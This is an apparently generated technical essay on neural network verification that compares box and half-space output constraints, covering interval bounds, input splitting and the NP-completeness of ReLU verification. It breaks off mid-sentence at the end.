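# Box and half-space output constraints in neural network verification

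## What a verifier is asked to prove about a network's outputs

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given range. Testing covers only the inputs somebody has tried, and the range usually contains infinitely many. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of the permitted outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set leads to a permitted output, or to find one that does not. The networks are typically image classifiers or controllers of physical systems.

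The permitted outputs can form a box, where each coordinate of the output vector has its own lower and upper limit, or a half-space, where the outputs satisfy one linear inequality that can involve several coordinates. For instance, a half-space constraint can require that the first output never fall below the second. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, showed that for two-level lattice networks, the worst-case bound on the computation a proof requires is lower for box constraints than for half-space constraints. Ordinary deep networks do not have that design, and we must define what a verifier proves before asking whether they share this advantage.

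### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes its input vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, which together make an affine map, and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network the activation is the rectified linear unit, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, write the whole network as

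f = Tₖ₊₁ ∘ σ ∘ Tₖ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₁,

where the T's are the affine maps, σ is the ReLU and k is the number of hidden layers. No ReLU follows the last map. Each output component is therefore a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, plus perhaps a constant, and it can be negative.

A very small network is enough to illustrate most of what follows. It has one input, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

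- x lies in [−1, 1]
- h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0)
- y₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂

For positive x, the neuron h₂ is zero and h₁ equals x, so the output is (2x, x). For negative x, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x, so the output is (−x, −x). The network is affine on each side of x = 0, and the two pieces meet there at (0, 0).

Like the small network, every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine function, meaning that finitely many polyhedra cover the input space and the function is affine on each. For a fixed set of active neurons, each ReLU either copies its argument or returns zero, so the layers collapse into a single affine map. When the input moves far enough to switch a neuron, a different affine map applies, but the output does not jump at the border. Much of the literature calls these functions "piecewise linear", although the pieces are really affine, as *Mathematical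 theory of deep learning* (2024) points out. Each piece corresponds to a pattern of active neurons, so a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ pieces, a bound that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) states. This bound allows the small network four pieces, but it has only two, because its two neurons are never both positive and are both zero only at x = 0.

Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved that any continuous piecewise affine function of n inputs can be computed exactly by a ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. How much depth is necessary is an open problem. Wang and Basu (2026) note in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* that nobody has yet found such a function that needs more than two hidden layers. For verification, the equivalence means that an architecture that can represent every continuous piecewise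 affine function, as the two-level lattice can, is as expressive as ReLU networks in general. It may need many more neurons for the same function, and it stores the affine pieces differently.

### The verification problem

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the early methods within one framework. They state the problem as an implication:

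x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

A verifier is asked to prove that a network f maps every x in the input set X to a point f(x) in the output set Y. In image classification, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. For a controller, X might be the range of sensor readings that the designer expects. X is very often a box, but the comparison between box and half-space constraints concerns the shape of Y.

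The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in X. The property holds exactly when this set lies inside Y.

In the small example, the reachable set consists of two straight segments that start at the origin, plotted with y₁ on the horizontal axis and y₂ on the vertical. The output moves along one segment to (2, 1) as x rises from 0 to 1, and along the other, steeper segment to (1, 1) as x falls from 0 to −1. The segments form a narrow V that leans to the right, and no input produces a point between its arms, such as (1.5, 1). The smallest box around the V, its bounding box, is 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1. Nearly all of that box is unreachable, including the corners (2, 0) and (0, 1).

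### Half-spaces, polytopes and boxes

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality,

{ y : c·y ≤ d },

where c is a vector of coefficients and d is a number. In the plane it is everything on one side of a line, together with the line.

A polytope is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Stacking the coefficient vectors as the rows of a matrix C gives the form { y : Cy ≤ d }, where d is now a vector with one entry per row. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) reserves "polytope" for a bounded set and calls the general case a polyhedron, while Liu and colleagues' definition does not require boundedness. The looser usage is more convenient because safety limits often restrict an output on one side only.

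A box, or hyper-rectangle, is the set

{ y : aₖ ≤ yₖ ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, m },

with m the number of output components. Liu and colleagues write the same set as |y − c| ≤ r, with a centre c and a radius r for each component. Ferlez and colleagues write it as a product of intervals and let the limits be infinite, which covers one-sided requirements and components that nobody wants to restrict.

A box in m dimensions is an intersection of 2m half-spaces, or fewer if some limits are infinite. Each upper limit yₖ ≤ bₖ is a half-space whose coefficient vector has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Each lower limit, rewritten as −yₖ ≤ −aₖ, is a half-space with −1 in that position. The bounding box in the example is defined by the four inequalities y₁ ≤ 2, −y₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≤ 1 and −y₂ ≤ 0. Any verifier that can handle an arbitrary half-space can also handle a box in at most 2m runs.

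The labels "box" and "half-space" overlap, because a limit on one output component is also a linear inequality, with a single non-zero coefficient. Such a limit can be checked without looking at the other components. An inequality with two or more non-zero coefficients is a coupled constraint, whose truth depends on several components at the same input. For example, y₂ ≤ y₁, or −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, is coupled. It holds everywhere on the V, because y₂ is half of y₁ on one arm and equal to it on the other. But the value of y₁ alone does not determine whether the constraint holds, since y₁ = 1 satisfies it when y₂ = 0.5 and violates it when y₂ = 1.5.

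A verifier can check the inequalities of any output polytope Cy ≤ d one at a time, even when they mix components, because "for every input, all the inequalities hold" means the same as "each inequality holds for every input". A box is the special case in which each inequality refers to a single output. It doesn't necessarily have fewer inequalities than other polytopes. For a classifier with ten classes, requiring the correct class i always to score highest means proving yᵢ > yⱼ for every other class j, which makes nine inequalities with two components in each. A box with finite limits on the same ten outputs needs twenty. If the box takes less computation to verify, the reason must be that each inequality takes less.

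### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return three answers about a property: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues define a sound verifier as one that returns "holds" only when the property does hold. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. A sound and complete verifier that always finishes decides every case correctly. All the methods in their survey are sound, but many are not complete.

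Incompleteness comes mostly from approximation. Computing the reachable set exactly can take a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set fits inside Y, so does the reachable set, and the verifier can correctly answer "holds". If it does not fit, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside Y may be unreachable.

The small network shows this with interval arithmetic, the simplest method, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound and carries the bounds forward. For x in [−1, 1], h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], and adding up the extremes gives y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [0, 2]. These output bounds are correct but loose, because they allow for h₁ = h₂ = 1, which never happens. They prove the requirement y₁ ≤ 3 but not y₁ ≤ 2, although the network satisfies both.

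That failure concerns a limit on a single component. An interval check compares computed bounds with permitted limits. The comparison takes almost no computation, and most of the effort goes into computing bounds that are tight enough. For ReLU networks, deciding every case exactly is NP-complete.

The rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, show how much practitioners value soundness. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must prove it by producing an input that the organisers can run.

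The definitions treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic with rounding. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), many existing solvers reason about the real-valued function and are therefore not sound for the program that actually runs. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, lets users explicitly permit such reasoning by declaring the variables as real. The distinction makes no difference to most of the comparison between constraint types, but it can decide cases very close to a limit.

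### Safe sets and unsafe sets

One can state the same property in two ways. Under the safe-set convention, Y contains the permitted outputs, and the task is to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every input x in X. Under the unsafe-set convention, the query specifies the forbidden outputs, and the task is to determine whether any input in X produces one. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) writes such a query as ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the input, and Q is a condition on the output that negates the desired property. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the desired answer is "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), meaning that no input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q. VNN-COMP also uses the unsafe-set convention, so its specifications define counterexamples.

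The terminology and notation can easily confuse readers. Ferlez and colleagues use the safe-set convention and write SAT when a property holds, the reverse of the competition's usage. The verification toolbox paper *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) includes a code example that passes a box of safe outputs to the verifier, but one of its diagrams uses Y for the undesired outputs.

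Requiring outputs to stay inside a set is logically equivalent to requiring them to stay out of its complement, but the verifier may have to handle a different shape. The complement of a half-space is another half-space, apart from the boundary, while the complement of a box with m outputs is a union of 2m half-spaces. For example, an output is outside the box 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1 if y₁ < 0, y₁ > 2, y₂ < 0, or y₂ > 1. Ferlez and colleagues remark that a verifier built for unsafe polytopes would therefore need 2m calls to prove one safe box. The competition's format allows disjunctions, so a single specification can include all 2m alternatives, though the verifier still has to rule out each of them.

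An unsafe box, unlike a safe one, couples the output components. To avoid it, the network must have at least one component outside its interval at every input, though not necessarily the same one each time. Suppose that the small network must avoid outputs with 1.5 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5. It does avoid them, since y₁ reaches 1.5 only when x is at least 0.75, and y₂ is then at least 0.75 too. But y₁ enters its forbidden interval for some inputs and y₂ enters its own for others, so no statement about one output alone proves that both are never in their forbidden intervals at the same input. The advantage claimed for box constraints therefore applies only to safe boxes, and Ferlez and colleagues say that their component-by-component formula does not carry over to the dual problem.

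VNN-LIB does not distinguish between the two types of constraint. The sample queries that Roy and colleagues print include a coupled and a decoupled condition, each written in one line. In the coupled case, the verifier searches for an input at which the first output is no larger than the second. In the decoupled case, it searches for an input at which a particular output is at most 0.5.

### The output sets that early verifiers accepted

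Early verifiers accepted a narrower range of output constraints. Liu and colleagues list the input and output sets that each of eighteen methods accepts, and the output sets vary considerably. The table below regroups the methods by output set. Its last two columns give the number of runs needed to prove a safe box with finite limits on m outputs and to prove one coupled inequality such as y₂ ≤ y₁. These counts follow from the definitions above, ignoring boundary points.

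| Permitted output set | Methods | Runs for a box | Runs for one coupled inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | ReluVal | 1 | 1, after adding a layer |
| Half-space | Duality, ConvDual, Certify, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip | 2m | 1 |
| Complement of a polytope | NSVerify, MIPVerify, ILP, Planet, Reluplex | 2m | 1 |
| Interval on a single output | DLV, Sherlock, BaB | m | 1, after adding a layer |
| Polytope | Neurify | 1 | 1 |
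| Bounded polytope | ExactReach, AI2, MaxSens | 1 | 1, with distant limits added |

The number of runs is a poor measure of effort, because a single run on a polytope may do internally what another tool does in 2m runs. The table is more useful for showing which check each technique performs directly. ExactReach, AI2 and MaxSens compute a reachable set, or an over-approximation of one, and test whether it fits inside a polytope. NSVerify and MIPVerify translate the network into a mixed-integer program and search for an input whose output is forbidden. These search methods usually need the forbidden set to be convex, so the permitted set is given as the complement of a polytope.

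Some entries reflect only programming convenience. Liu and colleagues wrote their own teaching versions of these methods, and they say that their code, not the theory, requires bounded polytopes. By 2021, Ferlez and colleagues could describe most verifiers as designed for arbitrary half-space properties or intersections of them, and their own restriction to boxes as unusual.

The restriction to a single output is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues give a general way around it. To check Cy ≤ d on a network f, append a linear layer with weights C and constants −d, then a layer that takes the maximum of the results. The enlarged network has one output,

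y′ = max(C f(x) − d),

and the original constraint holds exactly when y′ ≤ 0. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* relies on a reduction of this type when it assumes a single output without loss of generality. The construction works for coupled and decoupled rows alike, so any polytope constraint on f can become a one-sided limit on one component of a slightly larger network. Whether a constraint counts as coupled depends in part on where one takes the network to end.

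## What is lost when a linear constraint is checked through separate bounds

A verifier can check a coupled constraint without extending the network. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each output, then checks whether any combination of values within those bounds violates the constraint. This method is simple, but separate bounds do not show which output values can occur together, so the method fails to verify some constraints that hold. Practical methods usually produce bounds looser than the true range, which is a separate source of failure. To exclude it here, suppose that the bounds are the exact minimum and maximum of each output.

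### The exact test

Let R be the reachable set. Its support function is

h(c) = max { c·y : y ∈ R },

the largest value that the weighted sum c·y takes at any reachable output. The maximum exists whenever the input set is closed and bounded, because the network is continuous. A half-space constraint c·y ≤ d holds for every input exactly when h(c) ≤ d. If the largest value of c·y is at most d, so is every other value. If the largest value exceeds d, the output that attains it violates the constraint.

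The same criterion is standard in the verification of dynamical systems. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) encloses all the states that a linear system can reach and needs the support function in only one direction for each half-space of the safe region. For an output polytope Cy ≤ d, this means computing one number per row of C and comparing it with the matching entry of d.

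Bjørn and colleagues define the function for convex sets, but the reachable set of a ReLU network need not be convex, and the V in the running example is not. The definition still works for any compact non-empty set, and *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states it in that form. *Unbounded-Time Analysis of Guarded LTI Systems with Inputs by Abstract Acceleration* (2015) explains that for a set of arbitrary shape, the function describes the convex hull. The hull of the V is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). A half-space contains the V exactly when it contains the triangle, so the criterion stays exact. For the same reason, no half-space constraint that holds on the V can exclude (1.5, 1), which lies on the edge of the triangle although no input produces it.

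The bounding box comes from the same function. The upper limit of component k is uₖ = h(eₖ), where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, and the lower limit is lₖ = −h(−eₖ). *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) treats the enclosing box as the special case of a polyhedron whose face normals all point along the coordinate axes. The box therefore gives the values of h in 2m directions, but a coupled constraint depends on h in a different direction.

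### What the bounding box gives instead

With only the box to go on, the best available limit on c·y is its maximum over the box. Inside a box each component can move without regard to the others, so one can maximise the sum term by term. If cₖ is positive, the term cₖyₖ is largest at uₖ. If cₖ is negative, it is largest at lₖ, and if cₖ is zero the component drops out. Let qₖ = (lₖ + uₖ)/2 be the centre of the k-th interval and rₖ = (uₖ − lₖ)/2 its half-width. In every case the largest value of the term is cₖqₖ + |cₖ|rₖ, and the total is

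β(c) = c·q + Σ |cₖ| rₖ.

The constraint passes the box test when β(c) ≤ d.

Verifiers also use this formula inside the network, to carry intervals through a linear layer. Liu and colleagues write it with the positive and negative parts of the weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) prefer centres and half-widths, because that form takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. Components with a zero coefficient need no bounds. In *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2019) cite this as one benefit of splitting a reachable set into low-dimensional parts, since the analysis can skip the dimensions that do not affect the safety property.

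The box test is sound. If y is a reachable output, each yₖ lies between lₖ and uₖ, so each term cₖyₖ is at most its largest value over that interval. Adding these largest values gives c·y ≤ β(c) for every reachable y, so the true maximum h(c) is at most β(c). If β(c) ≤ d, then h(c) ≤ d.

### When the box test is exact

For a reachable output y, subtract c·y from β(c) term by term:

β(c) − c·y = Σ cₖ(uₖ − yₖ) + Σ |cₖ|(yₖ − lₖ),

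where the first sum runs over the components with cₖ > 0 and the second over those with cₖ < 0. Each term is the distance between yₖ and the extreme value that the box test assumed for it, multiplied by the size of the coefficient. No term can be negative.

The loss, β(c) − h(c), is the value of this expression at the output that maximises c·y. It is zero if and only if a single reachable output has yₖ = uₖ wherever cₖ is positive and yₖ = lₖ wherever cₖ is negative. If such an output exists, every term is zero there, so c·y = β(c) and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero, the terms at the maximising output sum to zero. None of them is negative, so each is zero, and that output has the required value of yₖ wherever cₖ is nonzero.

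A constraint with one non-zero coefficient always meets the condition, because it depends on only one extreme. Some reachable output attains that extreme, since lₖ and uₖ are the true minimum and maximum. Comparing the bounds with the limits of a safe box therefore decides the property exactly, even when the reachable set has a complicated shape and the outputs depend closely on one another.

The same expression also gives an upper bound on the loss. At an output vector that attains the relevant extreme of component j, the term for j is zero and each other term is at most |cₖ|(uₖ − lₖ), so the loss is at most the sum of these weighted widths over the components other than j. This holds for any choice of j, so for a constraint on two components, the loss is at most the smaller of the two weighted widths. If one of the two components barely varies over the input set, the loss is therefore small,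 even if the components are strongly dependent.

When every coefficient is non-zero, the signs of the coefficients determine one corner of the bounding box, and the test is exact only if the network reaches that corner. The test is exact for all half-space constraints only if the network reaches every corner, and a ten-dimensional box with no zero-width sides has 1,024 corners.

### The small network again

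The network reaches the corners (0, 0) and (2, 1) of the V's bounding box, [0, 2] × [0, 1], but not (2, 0) or (0, 1). The box test is therefore exact when the two coefficients have the same sign, but its bound is loose whenever the signs differ.

| Quantity | True range | Range over the bounding box |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y₁ + y₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| y₁ − y₂ | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
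| y₁ − 2y₂ | [−1, 0] | [−2, 2] |

The sum y₁ + y₂ couples the two outputs, but separate bounds still give its exact range. The box has centre (1, 0.5) and half-widths 1 and 0.5, so the formula bounds the difference y₁ − y₂ by 0.5 ± 1.5, or [−1, 2]. The true difference equals x on the right arm of the V and zero on the left arm, so it stays in [0, 1].

The property y₁ ≥ y₂ is therefore true, but the bounding box is not enough to prove it, because the box contains the unreachable corner (0, 1), where y₂ is larger. The separate bounds on y₁ and y₂ are already exact, so tightening them is not an option. An exact lower bound on y₁ − y₂ would prove the property. A box is only one way to enclose a reachable set, and *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) notes that the tightness of an enclosure depends heavily on its representation.

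Separate bounds give loose ranges for differences between outputs that rise and fall together, and for sums of outputs that move in opposite directions. For example, if two outputs always add up to 1 and each ranges over [0.2, 0.8], their bounding box allows sums from 0.4 to 1.6. The box still gives the exact range of their difference, [−0.6, 0.6].

### Overlapping scores

Classification depends on differences between scores, so this loss affects it directly. Suppose an input t varies over [−2, 2], and a classifier gives the correct class the score 5 + t and a rival class the score 3 + t. The correct class is ahead by 2 at every input, but its scores cover [3, 7] and the rival's cover [1, 5], so the intervals overlap.

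The box test subtracts the correct class's lowest score from the rival's highest, which gives 5 − 3 = 2, so it cannot rule out that the rival wins by 2. But the rival scores 5 only at t = 2, where the correct class scores 7. The difference is always −2, so the box bound is 4 too high, the largest error possible with two intervals of width 4. This classifier has no ReLU, so the error does not come from approximating a non-linear function.

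Gowal and colleagues use the same comparison to bound the margin between classes, with interval bounds in place of exact ones. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) applies it when the input is fixed but the network's weights may shift by a limited amount, as they might after retraining. The method computes the range of each class's score by mixed-integer programming and requires the target's minimum to be at least as high as every rival's maximum. In one example, the target ranges over [0.617, 0.91] and its two rivals over [0.08, 0.345] and [0.01, 0.038], so the target class is certain. If the ranges overlap so that no class passes, the paper calls the classification "undefined".

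With ℓ classes, that test requires solving ℓ optimisation problems, one to minimise the target's score and ℓ − 1 to maximise the rivals' scores. Under the same constraints, a solver could instead minimise the target's lead over each rival, which takes ℓ − 1 problems and avoids the precision lost by bounding the scores separately. With an exact solver and one target class, separate bounds therefore require one more problem. However, they can be reused. A lower and an upper bound on each of ten outputs, twenty bounds in total, are enough to run the box test for all 90 ordered pairs of classes, or for any linear constraint chosen later.

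### Why a failed test is inconclusive

If the rival's score is 3 − t instead of 3 + t, the intervals are still [3, 7] and [1, 5], but the rival wins by 5 to 3 at t = −2. The box test uses the same intervals in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the safe classifier from the unsafe one. When the test fails, we know only that β(c) > d. The true maximum h(c) may be on either side of d.

Failing the check does prove a violation if the constraint limits a single component and the bounds are exact. A violation is also certain if the smallest value over the box, c·q − Σ |cₖ|rₖ, exceeds d, because then every output violates the constraint.

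Gowal and colleagues' results show how often the test fails on safe cases. They allowed each pixel of a handwritten digit to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bounds failed to prove the classifier robust for 2.92% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 2.23% for a procedure based on an exact mixed-integer solver. The interval test therefore failed on at least 69 images for which the classifier was robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98% for changes of up to 2/255, a difference of 590 images. These counts include both the loss from comparing bounds separately and the looseness that arises inside the network. They also come from networks trained to have tight interval bounds, so they are a poor guide to ordinary networks.

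A verifier therefore needs a fallback when the check fails. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes the one in ReluVal, an early box-based tool. When the output interval allows a violation, ReluVal runs the network on a few randomly sampled inputs and reports any violation it finds as a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the input range and repeats the analysis on each part, giving up if it reaches a preset number of iterations.

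### Splitting the input set

Splitting the input set helps because it recovers some of the information about which outputs occur together. The verifier divides the input set into pieces, computes a bounding box for the outputs of each piece, and applies the test to each box. If every box passes, the constraint holds on the whole input set. The union of the small boxes fits the reachable set at least as closely as one large box. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) illustrates the gain with interval bounds on the two halves of an input set.

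In the scores example, splitting [−2, 2] at zero gives bounds of [3, 5] against the rival's [1, 3] on the left half, and [5, 7] against the rival's [3, 5] on the right. On each half, the two intervals share only an endpoint, which proves that the rival is never ahead but does not exclude a tie. On a piece of length δ, the box test bounds the rival's lead above by δ − 2, which is negative when δ is below 2, so splitting into three equal pieces also excludes ties.

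The argument extends to any ReLU network on a bounded input set, because such a network has a largest slope K: no output changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. On a piece whose points are at most δ apart, every output interval has width at most Kδ, so the loss is at most Kδ Σ |cₖ|. Halving δ halves this limit. If the constraint holds strictly, so that h(c) < d, a fine enough division will prove it. Bogomolov and colleagues likewise bound the error of a box approximation by the radius of the box. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves a similar linear scaling for a convex relaxation of a one-layer network.

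If a constraint holds with equality at some inputs, separate bounds may never prove it, however finely the input range is divided. For x between −b and −a, with 0 ≤ a < b, both outputs of the small network range over [a, b], so the box allows y₂ to exceed y₁ by b − a, the length of the piece. Cutting at x = 0 makes the network affine on each side but does not reduce the loss for y₁ ≥ y₂, because both new boxes still contain (0, 1). Twenty pieces of length 0.1 are enough to prove that y₂ exceeds y₁ by at most 0.1. Finer divisions can bring this bound arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite number of pieces proves y₁ ≥ y₂.

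The other difficulty is the number of pieces. Halving the range of every input produces 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs, which is 32 for a controller with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Verifiers can save work by refining only the pieces that still fail. In the small network, the piece [0.5, 1] passes immediately because y₁ is at least 1 there and y₂ is at most 1. Even so, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) finds it most useful for input sets that are large but have few dimensions. Many controllers have such input sets, but image classifiers have far more inputs, so for them it is usually more practical to bound the difference between two scores directly.

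## Proofs about general ReLU networks: a box is not an easier class of problem

A verifier that has each output's true minimum and maximum can decide exactly whether an output stays within a limit. But computing those values for a ReLU network with no special structure is, in the worst case, as hard as checking any other linear constraint on the outputs.

### The NP-completeness proof

Complexity theorists usually study verification as the search for a counterexample. They ask whether any input to a given network satisfies linear constraints on both the input and the output. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if one can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that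 one exists. Because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, the complementary task of proving that a property holds for every input is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify this complementary form.

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness had gaps. Sälzer and Lange addressed these gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their longer paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains the errors and repairs in full.

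To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange objected that the counterexample might have too many digits to write down. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. With that list fixed, the network is affine and the search becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. A standard theorem on linear programs then guarantees that a counterexample of reasonable length exists after all.

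The repaired argument also explains why the shape of the constraint matters so little. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ activity patterns, each of which gives one linear program. A brute-force check of c·y ≤ d maximises c·y under each pattern. The coefficients c appear only in the objective, so reducing the number of non-zero coefficients from ten to one changes neither the patterns nor the constraints of any linear program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the search takes polynomial time for any linear constraints on the outputs when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

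The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or", as in

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can then evaluate the formula with three small components:

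- A negation is 1 − x.
- A clause with entries a, b and c is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The conjunction is the sum of the m clause values, which equals m only if every clause is true.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the output m would be reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But the inputs are real numbers, and no set of linear inequalities restricts a number to the two values 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues therefore computed an extra output for each input,

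max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

and required it to lie in [0, ε], which was meant to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that for ε up to ½, every x in [0, 1] passes this test. The error is fatal to the encoding. If every variable is ½, then so is every negation, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, and each clause value is 1. The network would report that every formula is satisfiable.

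Sälzer and Lange's replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this change the translation is correct. They say an extended version of the Reluplex article contains a different repair.

Each output constraint in the proof limits one component, so the forbidden set is a box. But the limits must all hold at the same input, which couples the components. Proving that interval checks are hard on their own requires a network with a single output.

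### One output and one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange construct such a network. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, and with every input in [0, 1], its output is

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ),

where aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ are the entries of clause j. Two ReLUs make each absolute value, so the network has one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a penalty for every clause whose entries add up to less than 1. The output is therefore n/2 at some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

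Sälzer and Lange ask whether the exact value n/2 is reachable. The same network shows that an ordinary upper limit is just as hard to check, because the output cannot come close to n/2 without reaching it. Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and that each clause has three different variables. Take any input and round every coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so all three entries of that clause round to 0. Let s be the total distance that its three variables moved. Before rounding, the entries added up to s, so the penalty was at least 1 − s. The same three variables kept the first sum at or below n/2 − s. Together these give

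y ≤ (n/2 − s) − (1 − s) = n/2 − 1.

The limit y ≤ n/2 − ½ thus holds for every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses, and no assignment satisfies all eight. The largest output of the corresponding network is 0.5, and deleting any one clause raises it to 1.5.

A polynomial-time algorithm that computed the maximum of one output, or always approximated it with an error below ½, would therefore solve 3-SAT. *Iterated Narrow Networks* has a related result for a network four neurons wide that runs repeatedly on its own output. Approximating the network's lowest value with an error below ¼ is at least NP-hard, and it is undecidable if the number of runs is unlimited.

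Limits on one output are common in applications. To prove that a controlled system is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that when the candidate function is a ReLU network, checking the first two conditions alone is coNP-complete.

The search can be hard even when a network has few inputs, as controllers do. The 3-SAT network needs one input per variable, but *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves hardness even for one input and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the width, proving that the search is NP-complete for networks with one input in [0, 1], one output and only four neurons in each hidden layer. At width one, the search takes polynomial time because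 the function is monotone and has few pieces. Widths two and three remain open.

The construction encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one real number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The gap between the two digits lets a continuous function read them. One part of the network returns zero at the 2ⁿ valid codes and at a few points very close to shorter codes, and a later part corrects the output at those extra points. The remaining layers read the digits and count the false clauses. The output is zero somewhere if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ everywhere if it is not. Checking that the output of a network with one input is always at least ½ is therefore coNP-hard.

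Dividing [0, 1] into small pieces does not avoid the difficulty, because a steeper network needs more pieces, and here the steepness can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

A simple method can also fail on much smaller networks. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes a network with two hidden neurons that computes max(x, y) for x and y in [0, 1]. The output never exceeds 1, but a standard bounding method gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the verifier keeps halving the range of x, the bound on the piece next to x = 1 is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1) after n halvings, which is always greater than 1. A single cut along the line x = y makes the network affine on each side and finishes the proof.

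Unless P = NP, the proofs rule out an algorithm that decides every interval check in polynomial time. They are no guide to how long a verifier will take on a trained network, and tools settle many such queries quickly. If boxes turn out to be easier than half-spaces for some class of networks, the reason must be a property of those networks.

### Any polytope as a single upper limit

Interval checks are hard, and for a deep network, coupled constraints are no harder. The layers that Liu and colleagues append turn any coupled constraints into a single upper limit, max(Cf(x) − d) ≤ 0, on the output of a slightly larger network.

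For one half-space the appended layer needs no new neurons. The outputs are y = Wh + b, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer, so

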